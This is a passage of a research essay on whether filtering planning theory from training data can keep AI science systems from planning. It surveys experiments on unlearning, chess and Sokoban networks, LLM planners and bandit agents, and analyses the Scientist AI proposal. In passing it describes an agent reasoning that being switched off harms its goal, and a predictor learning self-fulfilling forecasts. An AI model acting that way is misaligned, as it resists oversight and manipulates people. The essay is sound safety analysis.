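O'Brien and colleagues note that filtering out toxic text has not reliably made models safer. They suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of the documents, and not for general tendencies. Although planning theory is precise, its uses appear in more than a small share of the technical literature. If they are right, a filter could probably stop a model from reciting the theory but might do much less to weaken its ability to plan.

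Repetition makes the theory harder to remove. Suppose a filter catches 99% of the relevant passages. If 100 passages in the training data state a particular fact about a virus, one will remain on average, and there is a 37% chance that none will. If a million passages explain or apply the idea of building a long plan from the best shorter ones, about 10,000 will remain.

Missing control theory would also be easier to supply in the prompt than missing biology. One page on the Bellman equation and value iteration applies to any decision problem with a known model, while an abstract about one virus helps with questions about that virus. O'Brien and colleagues think that collecting good training text on dangerous biology could be a serious obstacle for an attacker, and cite a cost of over $200,000 for the dataset and test questions they used. Books on control theory, by contrast, are in any university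 library. A science system might also get the theory without an attacker, since an engineer could give it a paper on reactor control during ordinary work.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as an open question whether filtering can limit dangerous capabilities that are closely tied to useful ones, as attacking computer systems is to defending them. Planning theory and control engineering are at least as hard to separate from each other.

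### Working out what the documents leave out

A model can sometimes infer a fact that no single training document states. Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, trained GPT-3.5 on thousands of distances between well-known cities and places with names like "City 50337". One of these places was Paris, but no training example gave its real name, and all the known cities were at least 2,000 kilometres away. When the researchers asked the model to name the five hidden cities, it was right 56% of the time on average, without seeing the distances again or reasoning in writing.

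In another test, the researchers trained the model on the inputs and outputs of 19 arithmetic functions, such as adding 14. It could then write definitions of most of the simple ones and work backwards from an output to the input.

This matters for planning because engineering data often pairs situations with good decisions, such as water levels with valve settings. A model that learns to predict the decisions might infer the rule behind them. But "choose the action with the best discounted future" is a much more complex rule than "add 14", and GPT-3.5 struggled even with functions that combined multiplication and addition. Treutlein and colleagues called the ability unreliable and thought models of the time were unlikely to show it in situations that mattered for safety. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks where they compared the two, and both models are now old.

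Later studies found other inferences of this kind. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes models that learned to make risky choices and could then report that they were risk-takers. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) mentions a model that learned to give birds their nineteenth-century names and then behaved as if it were living in that century. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) reports that models can use facts from earlier training to draw conclusions about later examples. In these cases the models inferred facts, simple rules or traits, which is a much smaller step than reconstructing a mathematical theory.

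### Removing one algorithm at a time

In *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing that step. They took three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters and used unlearning to make each forget one of 20 well-known algorithms. They then gave the model programming problems that the forgotten algorithm would solve quickly enough, and let it test its programs and revise them after failures. The table shows how often two of the models succeeded without hints on six of the algorithms.

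| Forgotten algorithm | What it does | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kadane | Finds the run of consecutive numbers with the largest sum | 96% | 98% |
| Dijkstra | Finds the shortest routes from one point | 55% | 88% |
| Floyd-Warshall | Finds the shortest routes between all pairs of points | 42% | 97% |
| Bellman-Ford | Finds the shortest routes from one point, even if some steps have negative lengths | 23% | 34% |
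| Hungarian | Finds the cheapest way to assign workers to jobs | 0% | 0% |
| Strassen | Multiplies large grids of numbers faster than the usual method | 0% | 0% |

Without hints, all three models failed to recover the same nine of the 20 algorithms. Both models recovered the first four algorithms in the table, which use the basic idea of dynamic programming. Given a step-by-step description in ordinary language, each wrote at least one working program for every algorithm. *Deep Ignorance* also found that filtered models can use information in the prompt.

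Zhao and colleagues' results do not establish that models can reinvent planning theory. They removed only one algorithm at a time, so a model that had forgotten Bellman-Ford still knew Dijkstra's algorithm and the general idea of dynamic programming. Unlearning was also incomplete. After being trained to forget Dijkstra's algorithm, the Qwen model still revealed knowledge of it in more than a quarter of its answers to test questions. The prompts also helped by specifying the problem and how fast the solution had to be, whereas an inventor usually has to work out what to look for.

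Other features of the experiment may make the models look less able than they are. Unlearning damaged Gemma's general mathematical ability, lowering its average score on a competition test from 82% to 68%. The score was 53% after it forgot the Hungarian algorithm, so its failure to reinvent that algorithm may be partly due to this damage. The models were also small.

One result supports filtering. Zhao and colleagues prevented four models from writing the names of the algorithms, without any unlearning. The average success rate fell by 23 percentage points, apparently because the models relied on the names to recall the methods. Removing the named theory from training data might therefore make a system noticeably worse at planning problems, even if it could still solve many of them.

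### The missing experiment

A better test would be to train otherwise identical models from scratch, with and without planning theory in their training data. Zhao and colleagues considered retraining for their own study but decided it would take too much computation. Testing one theory would need only a few models, however, and O'Brien and colleagues have already trained several of a useful size. No one seems to have published such a test for planning theory.

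The experiment would need at least four models, trained on equal amounts of text:

- Model A learns from unfiltered data.
- Model B learns from data without the named theory.
- Model C learns from data without the named theory or its recognisable uses.
- Model D learns from data without a different set of technical documents, as large as the set removed for model C.

Model D is included because removing so much technical writing, on any subject, could make a model worse at planning. If C plans worse than D, the missing theory is a more likely cause.

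Deciding what to remove for model C would be difficult. *Unlearning as Ablation* (Yang, 2025) proposes testing whether a model can rediscover a result by first removing everything that leads to it, including paraphrases, supporting results and indirect chains of reasoning. Yang calls this material the result's forget-closure. For the Bellman equation, it would probably include the Hamilton-Jacobi equation and much of analytical mechanics, which a physics system needs. Researchers could instead remove the material in stages and record when the models' physics scores start to fall.

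Researchers could test the models on control engineering, physics and planning in unfamiliar environments. In the control test, each model would design a controller for a simulated plant, such as a set of connected tanks with slow valves. The physics test would cover mechanics and other subjects whose mathematics overlaps with control. In the planning test, the models would play games in which the choice with the best immediate reward leads to a low total reward. These games would have invented rules and meaningless labels so that the models couldn't recall a known solution. The models should take every test both with and without a page of planning theory in the prompt.

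If models B and C were worse at control engineering but planned as well as D in the invented games, the filter would have made them less useful without making them less able to pursue goals. If they planned much worse but kept their physics and most of their engineering, there would be a good case for filtering. But if reading one page of theory then restored their planning, the developers would also have to control everything the system reads. If planning, physics and engineering all declined together, building a capable science system without the theory would look unrealistic.

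The models would have to be good enough at planning for a difference to show. Rathi and Radford found that their models with fewer than 1.8 billion parameters were too weak for medical exam questions to reveal whether filtering had worked. Even their largest models did poorly on such tests until the pair switched to a more educational selection of web pages. Planning several steps ahead in an unfamiliar game may require considerably larger models. Developers also usually train large models further on tasks, which may teach planning without any text about it. Researchers would therefore need to test each model before and after that stage.

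## Planning skill that arises without the texts

In the experiment just described, some models would have to plan without having read any planning theory. The people who created the theory also had to plan without it, and several of them reached related results by largely separate routes.

### Separate discoveries

In the 1940s Pierre Massé, an engineer in the French electricity industry, studied how much water a hydroelectric dam should release when nobody knows how much rain will fall. Suppose a unit of water would generate electricity worth 30 francs today. If it stays in the reservoir until winter, it will be worth 20 francs in a wet year and 60 in a dry one. If wet and dry years are equally likely, the stored water is worth 40 francs on average, so the operator should keep it. This is the same comparison as in the Bellman equation. Massé published his analysis in 1946, three years before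 Bellman began working on multi-stage decisions at RAND.

The statistician Abraham Wald came to a similar problem through wartime munitions inspection. Inspectors had to decide how many shells to test before accepting or rejecting a batch, and testing a fixed number wastes shells when the early results are clear. In Wald's sequential analysis, from 1943, the inspector keeps a running ratio of how likely the results would be from a bad batch to how likely they would be from a good one, and stops when the ratio gets high or low enough. Suppose 5% of shells in a good batch are duds and 20% in a bad one. Each dud multiplies the ratio by 4, and each working shell multiplies it by about 0.84. If the inspector stops at 19 to 1 either way, three duds in a row reject the batch and 18 working shells in a row accept it. Wald's rule is a policy that picks an action for each belief, as in a POMDP.

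Magnus Hestenes, an American specialist in the calculus of variations, wrote a RAND memorandum in 1950 about the fastest flight paths for aircraft. The memorandum contained much of the maximum principle, which Pontryagin's group in Moscow announced several years later. The Soviet group also started from a problem about manoeuvring aircraft.

These discoveries were less independent than they look. Hestenes, Bellman and Isaacs all worked at RAND around 1950. Kenneth Arrow, David Blackwell and Meyer Girshick also worked there at about that time, and in 1949 they published a treatment of Wald's problem that works backwards from the last possible test. Massé and Pontryagin are the clearest cases of independent discovery, but Massé did not produce a general theory.

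Still, the list suggests that a capable system could work out much of the theory without the texts. The theory's discoverers started from probability and the calculus of variations, which a system trained on physics would also know. Most of them also had a practical problem that called for the new idea, and a system that worked on dams or aircraft would meet the same problems. But they were some of the best applied mathematicians of their time, and the list leaves out everyone who worked on such problems without finding the theory. Weaker systems might fail too, so filtering could delay rediscovery even if it could not prevent it.

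### Look-ahead in a chess network

A system may also learn to plan as people do, without working out any theory. Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine built like AlphaZero, is a possible example. It normally combines a neural network with tree search, but the network alone plays strongly. The network could do this by recognising patterns on the board, without considering future moves.

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, tested whether a chess network looks ahead when choosing a move. They switched off the tree search and chose about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved and a weaker version did not. In one puzzle, White sacrifices a knight on g6, a black pawn has to take it, and a white rook then gives checkmate on h4. If the network chooses the knight move because of the checkmate, its internal numbers for h4 should affect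 that choice.

To check this, the researchers replaced the network's internal numbers for one square at a time with those from a slightly altered position. Replacing the numbers for the square where White's second move would end typically reduced the network's preference for the correct first move by the equivalent of a drop in probability from 50% to 13%. Replacing those for most other squares had far less effect. The researchers also trained a probe, a simple program that reads a network's internal numbers, to predict where that second move would end. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% when they used a network with random settings.

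The puzzles were unusually complex, and the network had solved all of them, so the results do not show how often it looks ahead in ordinary positions. Jenner and colleagues also tested only one line of play per puzzle. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports that the same network considers several lines and can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, although this varies greatly with the position.

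Nobody gave this network a text on planning, but it learned from a planner. It trained on data from games in which an earlier version of Leela used tree search, and it learned to predict the search's choices. An engineering system could learn the same way. If its training data includes records from a plant run by model predictive control, those records will contain thousands of the controller's decisions, even after developers have removed every paper on the method.

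Look-ahead does not always determine the network's move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) reports 8,648 puzzles in which the middle of the network favoured the winning move but the network played a different one. Look-ahead worked normally in these positions. Most of the winning moves were sacrifices, and the network usually played a quiet move instead, apparently because its last layers favour safe play. With its internal numbers adjusted to weaken this tendency, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles. Tests of a system's behaviour could therefore underestimate how well it can plan.

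### Planning in Sokoban

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small warehouse. The player cannot pull them, so a box pushed into the wrong corner stays there and makes the puzzle unsolvable. Deciding whether a Sokoban puzzle can be solved is PSPACE-complete, like the planning problems without chance described earlier.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that had learned the game by trial and error over 250 million steps. "Model-free" means nobody built a world model or a search procedure into the network. It also had no planner to imitate, so it is a better test than the chess network.

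The researchers trained probes to predict, for each square, whether the agent would later push a box off it and in which direction. Together, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The agent seemed to extend several of these routes at once, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. It sometimes started with an obvious route, then switched to a longer one when the first turned out to be blocked.

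To test whether the agent used these plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short and a long solution and altered the agent's internal numbers to favour the long one. Altering the last layer made the agent walk the long way round in 98.8% of attempts, compared with 27.8% for random changes of the same size. It made the agent push a box along the longer route in 80.6% of attempts, compared with 4.1% for random changes. Altering earlier layers had a weaker effect on box pushing.

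The agent's plans also improved when it had to stand still for five steps before moving, which gave it more time to compute. During training, this extra time began to help it solve more levels at about the stage when probes could reliably decode its plans. An agent that relied on a collection of fixed reflexes would gain little from the extra time.

This is good evidence that planning can arise without texts, worked examples or a built-in model, but the network's design suited the game. Its memory was a grid the same size as the board, and it ran three rounds of computation before every step. Sokoban also involves no chance, and the whole board is visible. Bush and colleagues found some evidence of planning in a different type of network and in a small version of Pacman, but say it is still unknown whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

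People had also supplied the reinforcement learning method that trained the agent. Developers write the training program, so it would still contain planning theory even if the texts an agent reads did not.

### Learning rules that programs discover

Programs can now find parts of that training method too. A reinforcement learning rule specifies how an agent should change after each experience. Most such rules have the agent predict future rewards and use the predictions to adjust its behaviour. In 2020, *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* called it an open question whether a program could find alternatives to basic concepts such as value functions, which predict future rewards. It presented a method that learns both what to predict and how to use the predictions.

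Researchers at Google DeepMind did this on a much larger scale in *disco rl* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025). Their learning rule was a neural network that started with random settings, so at first it was useless. Many agents, each in its own environment, learned using this shared rule. The program estimated how well they performed, worked out which changes to the rule would have helped, made those changes, and repeated the process. The agents also made predictions, and the rule, rather than the researchers, determined what those predictions were about.

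Oh and colleagues produced the first rule from 57 Atari games, then used it to train new agents in two other collections of environments not used to produce it. They produced a second rule from all three collections and tested both rules on Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban. They report that the rules matched or beat the best existing ones on several benchmarks, and that adding more varied environments improved them. Some of the predictions anticipated large rewards, and others anticipated how undecided the agent would be later.

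This is a kind of rediscovery, since a prediction of large rewards resembles part of a value function. But the result is a set of network weights that happens to work, with no theorem or explanation that a person could read. People also designed the process that improved the rule and decided that agents should earn rewards and make predictions. It is less clear how this approach compares with others, since *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a severe lack of comparisons between ways of learning such algorithms.

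### Language models on new planning tasks

The chess and Sokoban networks each plan in one game. Large language models can attempt any problem described to them, but until recently they were bad at planning. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025, revised 2026) tested them on 360 new tasks in eight domains from a planning competition, including stacking up to 477 blocks, running an elevator, making sandwiches for children with allergies and coordinating planetary rovers.

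Each prompt contained a formal description of the possible actions, the starting situation and the goal, along with solved examples from two other domains. The models had one attempt per task and could not use other software. A separate program checked every plan. The researchers then repeated the test with every name replaced by a random string, so that a model could no longer tell from the words that a task was about elevators. The renaming makes no difference to classical planners, the specialised search programs used for comparison.

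| System | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with scrambled names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu, the best classical planner | 234 | 234 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

Gemini's written reasoning shows that it consistently recognised Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport from their structure when they were scrambled, so it might have remembered similar problems from its training. It never recognised the other four domains. Scrambling reduced its total in those from 141 solved tasks to 134, and in the domains it recognised from 104 to 97. Memory of particular domains therefore cannot explain most of its success. Its results were uneven, though, and even with ordinary names it solved only 16 of the 45 rover tasks, while Scorpion Maidu solved 31.

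Gemini also used far more computation than the classical planners, which ran on a single processor core with 8 gigabytes of memory and typically solved tasks within seconds. Language models need large clusters of specialised chips, and DeepSeek-R1 alone takes up more than 1,000 gigabytes of memory. Gemini wrote much longer chains of reasoning when the names were scrambled, so part of its strong result came from extra computation. The test accepted any valid plan, and Corrêa and colleagues say that classical planners still have a decisive advantage at finding the shortest one.

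Using the same skill may take less computation if the model writes a program instead of planning each task itself. In *Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning*, Chen, Zenn and colleagues (2025) asked a language model once per domain to write a program that chooses actions, then ran that program on every task. In total, the programs solved more tasks than classical planners did within the same time and memory. The models sometimes wrote better programs when the names were meaningless, although Chen and colleagues want more experiments before drawing conclusions.

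All of these models were almost certainly trained on texts about planning. In Blocksworld, Gemini often started by putting every block on the table, which Corrêa and colleagues call a well-known strategy. The study is evidence that one system can plan in many domains, but it does not test whether a model could work out planning methods on its own.

GPT-3.5's training data presumably included plenty about planning too, but it solved none of the tasks. Corrêa and colleagues think GPT-5's improvement probably comes from its training on problems that require reasoning. The models also differ in other ways, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of that training. Together with the Sokoban agent, though, the comparison suggests that training on texts about planning is neither sufficient nor necessary for planning skill, and that practice on hard problems may matter more.

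### Red cars and blue cars

In September 2021, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, debated in writing whether an AI could be very good at science without being good at pursuing goals in the world.

Yudkowsky compared the problem to training a system to drive only red cars. The system might never drive a blue car, but its skill with red ones would work almost as well for blue ones. He thought solving hard intellectual problems and making dangerous plans overlap to a similar degree, because both require searching for actions that lead to a chosen result. He accepted that a theorem-prover might become superhuman while staying narrow. He was more worried about science, where a system has to model the real world and plan experiments.

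Ngo replied that people pursue goals partly because evolution rewarded their ancestors for doing so, and that AI systems trained on scientific questions would lack this history. Such systems might understand the world better than people do while being much less "agentic", by which he roughly meant pursuing large-scale aims over long periods. For example, a system trained on experiments lasting a few hours or days might lose track of its task after a week. Ngo cited GPT-3, which could do some reasoning but showed little sign of pursuing goals.

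One way to tell whether a system has learned only shallow patterns is to give it a problem slightly outside its training data and see whether it fails. Scrambling the names in planning tasks is one such test. GPT-4.1 failed it completely, while Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 6% fewer tasks than with the original names. Gemini's planning skill evidently does not depend much on what a task is about, as Yudkowsky would expect.

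That result doesn't show whether planning skill learned in one subject transfers to another, because Gemini's training covered almost every subject. A proper test would train a system only on engineering and then give it planning problems about something else. The learning rules that Oh and colleagues found come closer, since a rule discovered on Atari games also worked in very different environments. But only the rule carried over, and each new agent still had to learn its environment from experience. The Sokoban agent coped with extra boxes and with walls that appeared during play, but these are much smaller changes than a new subject.

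The planning study also gives Ngo's position some support. Its language models wrote several valid plans of more than 200 steps, but only because someone asked them to, and nothing in the study suggests they had aims of their own. Such long plans weaken the idea that these systems quickly lose coherence, but writing a plan in one answer is much easier than following it for weeks while things go wrong.

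Ngo had asked about a planner that only writes down plans for hypothetical situations. Yudkowsky thought this could be somewhat safer, but pointed out that it becomes dangerous if someone gives it a description of the actual world as the hypothetical situation. This objection applies to the planning study, because although its tasks were imaginary, Gemini could presumably take a description of a real delivery network in the same format. The chess results also suggest that a system that doesn't act on its plans may need little alteration before it does, since a small change inside the chess network made it play many of the winning moves it had found and rejected.

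Yudkowsky expected skills to generalise, but he still wanted developers to keep a system away from dangerous topics that its work did not require. He expected the first workable approach to alignment to consist mostly of such avoidance. These views are compatible because a planner needs facts about what it is planning for, as well as skill. Every prompt in the planning study listed all the possible actions and their effects. Nobody can write such a list for a government or a group of inspectors, so a system would have to learn about them from its training data or by experiment. The filtering studies suggest that developers can keep some of these facts out of the training data, even if planning skill arises anyway. That protection weakens whenever a user describes the people involved in enough detail.

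## Knowing the theory and running a planning loop

The language models in the planning study wrote each plan in a single answer, and nobody carried the plans out. A system that pursues a goal has to keep going after its first answer, which requires several things that knowledge of planning theory does not provide.

### What a loop adds

Suppose an engineer asks an AI system to design a controller for the incubator described earlier. The system calculates the three gains, the engineer enters them, and the system does nothing further. Another laboratory connects the same system to an incubator's heater and tells it to keep some cell cultures alive until the end of March.

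| What a loop needs | Designing the controller on request | Looking after the incubator |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | A correct answer | Live cultures on 31 March |
| Memory | The engineer's question | A log of temperatures, settings and faults |
| Means to act | Text that the engineer may ignore | The heater, and perhaps an account for ordering parts |
| Feedback | None, unless the engineer comes back | A temperature reading every minute |
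| Persistence | Stops after answering | Continues until the end of March |

The system knows the same control theory in both laboratories, but only the second gives it a reason to find a replacement if the heater fails. If it looked far enough ahead, it might also calculate that the cultures are less likely to survive if someone switches the system off.

An ordinary PID temperature controller also has everything in the table: a target temperature, a running sum of past errors, a heater, a thermometer and continuous operation. It is harmless because it can only change the heater setting and has no model of anything else. A loop becomes worrying when it also has broad knowledge and many possible actions.

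Adding a loop to a language model takes little work. A short program can send the model its goal and a log of events, run the command the model writes, add the result to the log and repeat. A system built only to answer questions can therefore become an agent without further training, although it may not be a good one.

### The right calculation and the wrong button

Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, tested whether a model that can work through an exploration algorithm will also act on the result. They let Gemma 2 27B, an open model from Google, make 50 presses on a set of buttons whose average rewards it didn't know. The prompt told it to write down the upper-confidence-bound algorithm, calculate every button's score and choose accordingly. An unpressed button gets an infinite score, so the algorithm tries every button at least once.

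The model's calculations identified the right button 87% of the time. In those cases, it pressed that button only 21% of the time. It made the greedy choice, the button with the highest score among those it had already tried, 58% of the time. The paper's introduction gives 64% for greedy choices and an appendix gives 89% for correct calculations, without explaining the differences. The 58% figure is the better one because it appears in both the main account of the experiment and its chart.

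Researchers call this the knowing-doing gap. In one example from the paper, the model gave the untried buttons infinite scores. It then chose green, which it had already pressed seven times, because green's score was "high enough to warrant another try". One could also call this a gap in knowledge, since someone who fully understood what an infinite score meant would not have chosen green.

Other models fail earlier. *PaperGuide* (2026) reports a similar test with three options. Qwen 2.5 7B identified the right one only 13.7% of the time, and then chose it in 41.6% of those cases. Guessing would be right a third of the time, so many of its answers may not have contained a usable calculation.

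Small changes in wording also affect how well models explore. In *Exploration with Foundation Models*, Sasso, Conserva and colleagues (2025) told several models either to pull the lever with the highest chance of success or to find out which lever that was. The models explored much more efficiently with the second instruction. With it, GPT-4 did about as well as standard algorithms when the success rates of two levers differed by at least 0.4, but it struggled when they differed by 0.2. GPT-4 evidently had some ability to explore that it used only when the prompt asked for it.

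Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026) found in *Semantic Bandits* that models explore less when the options have meaningful names. This helps when the names fit the rewards but seriously hurts performance when they don't. Models also explored much more after negative rewards than after equivalent positive ones. The standard algorithm ignores names, and subtracting ten points from every reward would not change its choices.

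### Supplying the algorithm

Schmied and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train smaller versions of Gemma, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, on their own reasoning. Both then had lower regret, and the 2-billion-parameter model also tried more of the buttons. The researchers conclude that the training narrowed the knowing-doing gap, but their evidence is indirect because they had measured the gap itself only in the 27-billion-parameter model.

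A much simpler remedy was to make the model try every button once before choosing freely. With this rule, the 27-billion-parameter model performed nearly as well as the standard algorithm.

*EVOLVE* (Nie, Su and colleagues, 2024) gave models more help. The prompt listed each option's average reward and exploration bonus, so the model only had to add the two numbers and pick the option with the largest total. It also trained one model on the algorithm's choices. The win rates in the table are the percentage of comparisons with other set-ups in which a model earned significantly more reward. In the film task, the best choice depended on the viewer's tastes.

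| Set-up | Simple bandits | Recommending films |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, given only past choices and rewards | 27.7% | 0% |
| Flash, given the algorithm's numbers | 32.2% | 46.4% |
| Flash, trained on the algorithm's choices (best version) | 65.6% | 89.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, given only past choices and rewards | 45.5% | 7.1% |
| Pro, given the algorithm's numbers | 59.6% | 64.3% |
| The algorithm itself | 90.6% | 96.4% |

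The numbers helped most in the film task, where they are hard to calculate. In the simple bandit tasks, Pro did just as well with a summary of how often it had tried each option and that option's average result, so the exploration bonus apparently added nothing. Two small Gemma models did worse with the algorithm's numbers than without them. Even Flash often failed to use them well. In one group of tasks, it chose the best option in 17% of 1,000 rounds, compared with 65% for the algorithm.

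Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Greedy Wins*, trained small Qwen models until they matched standard bandit algorithms, including in runs six times as long as those in training. But the trained models were more likely than untrained ones to stop exploring too early. Some of those trained to imitate the upper-confidence-bound algorithm beat it on average by giving up sooner on options with poor early results. A policy with a high average score can therefore still fail badly when the first few results are misleading.

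Arumugam and Griffiths instead used a separate copy of a language model for each step of posterior sampling. One copy keeps a written summary of what is known and what is uncertain. Another uses the summary to make a specific guess about how the environment works, and a third acts as if the guess were correct. None of the prompts includes an instruction to explore.

They tested the posterior-sampling agent on a lock with three different digits, which gives 720 possible codes, and allowed eight attempts. It found the codes faster than other agents based on language models. In the word game Wordle, none of the other agents did significantly better than it, even when they used DeepSeek-R1 and it used the weaker GPT-4o.

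The method still needs a capable model for each step. In another test, an agent earned 0.005 points for staying at the bottom of a river and 1 point for swimming to the top, but each attempt to swim upstream succeeded only 35% of the time. The agent did badly when it used GPT-4o, but when it used o1-mini, a model trained to reason, it did about as well as ordinary posterior sampling. In a longer river, its planning began to fail again.

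In these experiments, the program around the model contained part of the theory. Filtering planning theory from a science model's training data would not stop someone else from putting it into such a program. A model's poor exploration is also an unreliable safeguard, since one rule about untried buttons brought the largest Gemma model close to the standard algorithm's performance.

### Running a warehouse for six months

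The bandit experiments mostly used older models. In *STOCKTAKE*, Deb and Krishnan (2026) had four newer ones manage an electronics importer's stock for 26 simulated weeks. Each week, the model read reports, explained what it thought was happening and placed an order. Six hidden problems could arise, including port congestion, a failing supplier and a change in demand. Shipping by sea cost $4 a unit and usually took three weeks, air freight cost $15, and each missed sale cost $20.

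A score of 0 in the table means a model spent as much as a simple rule that reorders up to a fixed level regardless of warning signs. A score of 1 means it did as well as a Bayesian program that receives the same reports, tracks the probability of each hidden problem, and tests possible orders in about 200 simulated futures.

| Model | Hidden problems it named | Average score | Runs that cost less than the simple rule |
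|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.62 | 42 of 50 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 0.49 | 40 of 50 |
| Grok 4.5 | 87% | −0.13 | 21 of 50 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84% | −0.23 | 28 of 50 |

The models usually named a problem in the week it began, and the two with the worst scores were slightly quicker than the others. The models differed much more in what they did next. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 noticed that a port was becoming congested and skipped its sea order that week. It placed some orders later, but the blocked port delayed them. Six weeks after it noticed the congestion, its shelves had been empty for two weeks. It then stopped ordering by sea entirely because 104 units were already on their way, but that figure included units stuck behind the port. The Bayesian program kept placing modest orders, which arrived as the port cleared.

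DeepSeek-V4-Pro overreacted to a canal closure that lasted two weeks. It fixed its freight rate for four weeks, flew in stock and ordered another 80 units, although it was selling about 20 a week and had 117 in transit. It was still paying for the extra stock after the canal reopened. GPT-5.4 tended to do too little, and never fixed its rate in 87% of its runs with a spike in freight prices.

Deb and Krishnan conclude that the models fail at control rather than at working out what is wrong, but some of the shortfall could come from missing knowledge. The Bayesian program had the true probability of each problem starting and ending, while the models had only a verbal description. A model that correctly identifies a blocked port may therefore still misjudge how long it will stay blocked. The study also covers only one kind of task, with one run per model in each of 50 situations.

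### Longer tasks with the same theory

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a task's length by how long a skilled person would need to do it, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives 3.5 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023). In May 2026, METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. The comparison is rough because METR changed its estimation method in March, which lowered recent models' figures by up to 20%, and because it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

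The Bellman equation has been in textbooks for decades, so GPT-4 had presumably seen it many times in training. None of the experiments described here tested whether GPT-4 could explain it. Access to the theory can hardly explain much of the increase. Practice on long tasks, broader knowledge and better programs around the models are more likely causes, but METR's figures do not separate their effects.

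### An AI that does not want anything

Most of these researchers want models to act better on what they know, but researchers at LawZero, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, want a system that knows a great deal and does not act. *The Scientist AI*, by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, describes the design.

"Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks" divides agency into affordances (the actions available to a system), goal-directedness (preferring some outcomes to others) and intelligence (the ability to learn, remember and reason). A system is an agent to the extent that it has all three. The Scientist AI that the paper proposes would have as much intelligence as possible but few affordances and no goals of its own. It would learn from human writing in general, so nobody would need to remove planning theory or any other subject from its training data.

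Human writing is full of people pursuing goals, and a model that learns to imitate it may learn to do the same. The designers would therefore rewrite the training text to say who claimed what. For example, "The satellite's motion is governed by Newton's laws" might become "An engineering team used Newton's laws in its report." The system could then learn how people argue and persuade without adopting their claims.

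The system has an estimator, which gives probabilities, and a generator, which proposes explanations and hypotheses. The generator may produce misleading arguments, but it can do nothing without the estimator's approval. The estimator's training must never reward it for the effects its answers have on the world, which rules out ordinary reinforcement learning.

A prediction can affect what it predicts. Suppose a bank has a 10% chance of failing if the estimator publishes a figure of 10%, but a 95% chance if it publishes 95%, because customers then withdraw their money. Both predictions are accurate, but common scoring methods would give the second a better score on average because the outcome is more certain. A system that learned from its scores could therefore learn to publish figures that make banks fail. Fornasiere and colleagues would instead ask during training how likely failure would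 be if the system answered 10%, 95% or some other figure. They say getting accurate answers to such questions is still an open problem, and the system itself is still under development.

### Can a predictor avoid planning?

Hubinger doubted that modelling and optimisation can be separated, because predicting what an agent would do may require working out the agent's best action. Leela's chess network, for example, learned to look ahead by predicting a planner's choices. To predict a skilled chemist's next experiment, a Scientist AI might similarly need to plan experiments.

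One reply is that working out a plan is different from preferring its result. A system could find White's best move in chess without preferring that White win. This answers part of the doubt, but the system would still have a planning ability that someone could use.

Fornasiere and colleagues also suggest barring the public from asking how agents would behave, such as what an expert chemist would do to make LSD. This rule would block Hubinger's question directly, but it could be hard to apply. For example, they want the system to answer whether a policy would reduce carbon emissions, which depends on how people respond to the policy.

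Optimisation can also happen outside the predictor. If the laboratory asks the predictor how likely the cell cultures are to survive at each of ten heater settings and then uses the best one, it has turned the predictor into a one-step planner. Planning three settings in a row would mean asking about 1,000 combinations, which a short program could do automatically. MuZero's tree search uses its learned model in much the same way. Fornasiere and colleagues accept that people could misuse the Scientist AI, and think access will need restrictions and regulation.

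### Dangerous plans

A further objection is that a powerful enough plan is dangerous whoever carries it out. Suppose a system compares millions of ways to remove carbon dioxide from the air and recommends the cheapest. That plan releases a microbe that later damages the oceans, an effect the scoring left out. Although the system has no goals and cannot release anything, the people who follow its plan have a goal and the means to act, and they will keep working until they have released the microbe.

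People could check each step before taking it, which works as long as they understand the plan. Kumar and Garrabrant's argument about the transit network gives some reason to trust such checks more if the planner has no model of the people making them. But the most useful plans from a very capable system may be those nobody else could have devised, and these would be the hardest to check.

A plan is also weaker than a loop, because it cannot respond to anything its author did not foresee. Someone who wrote 26 weeks of stock orders in advance could not react when the port closed. This weakness is a protection, but it disappears if the plan includes a program for people to run, since the program can observe and respond. Hubinger similarly worried that STEM AI might create other models that were not confined to science.

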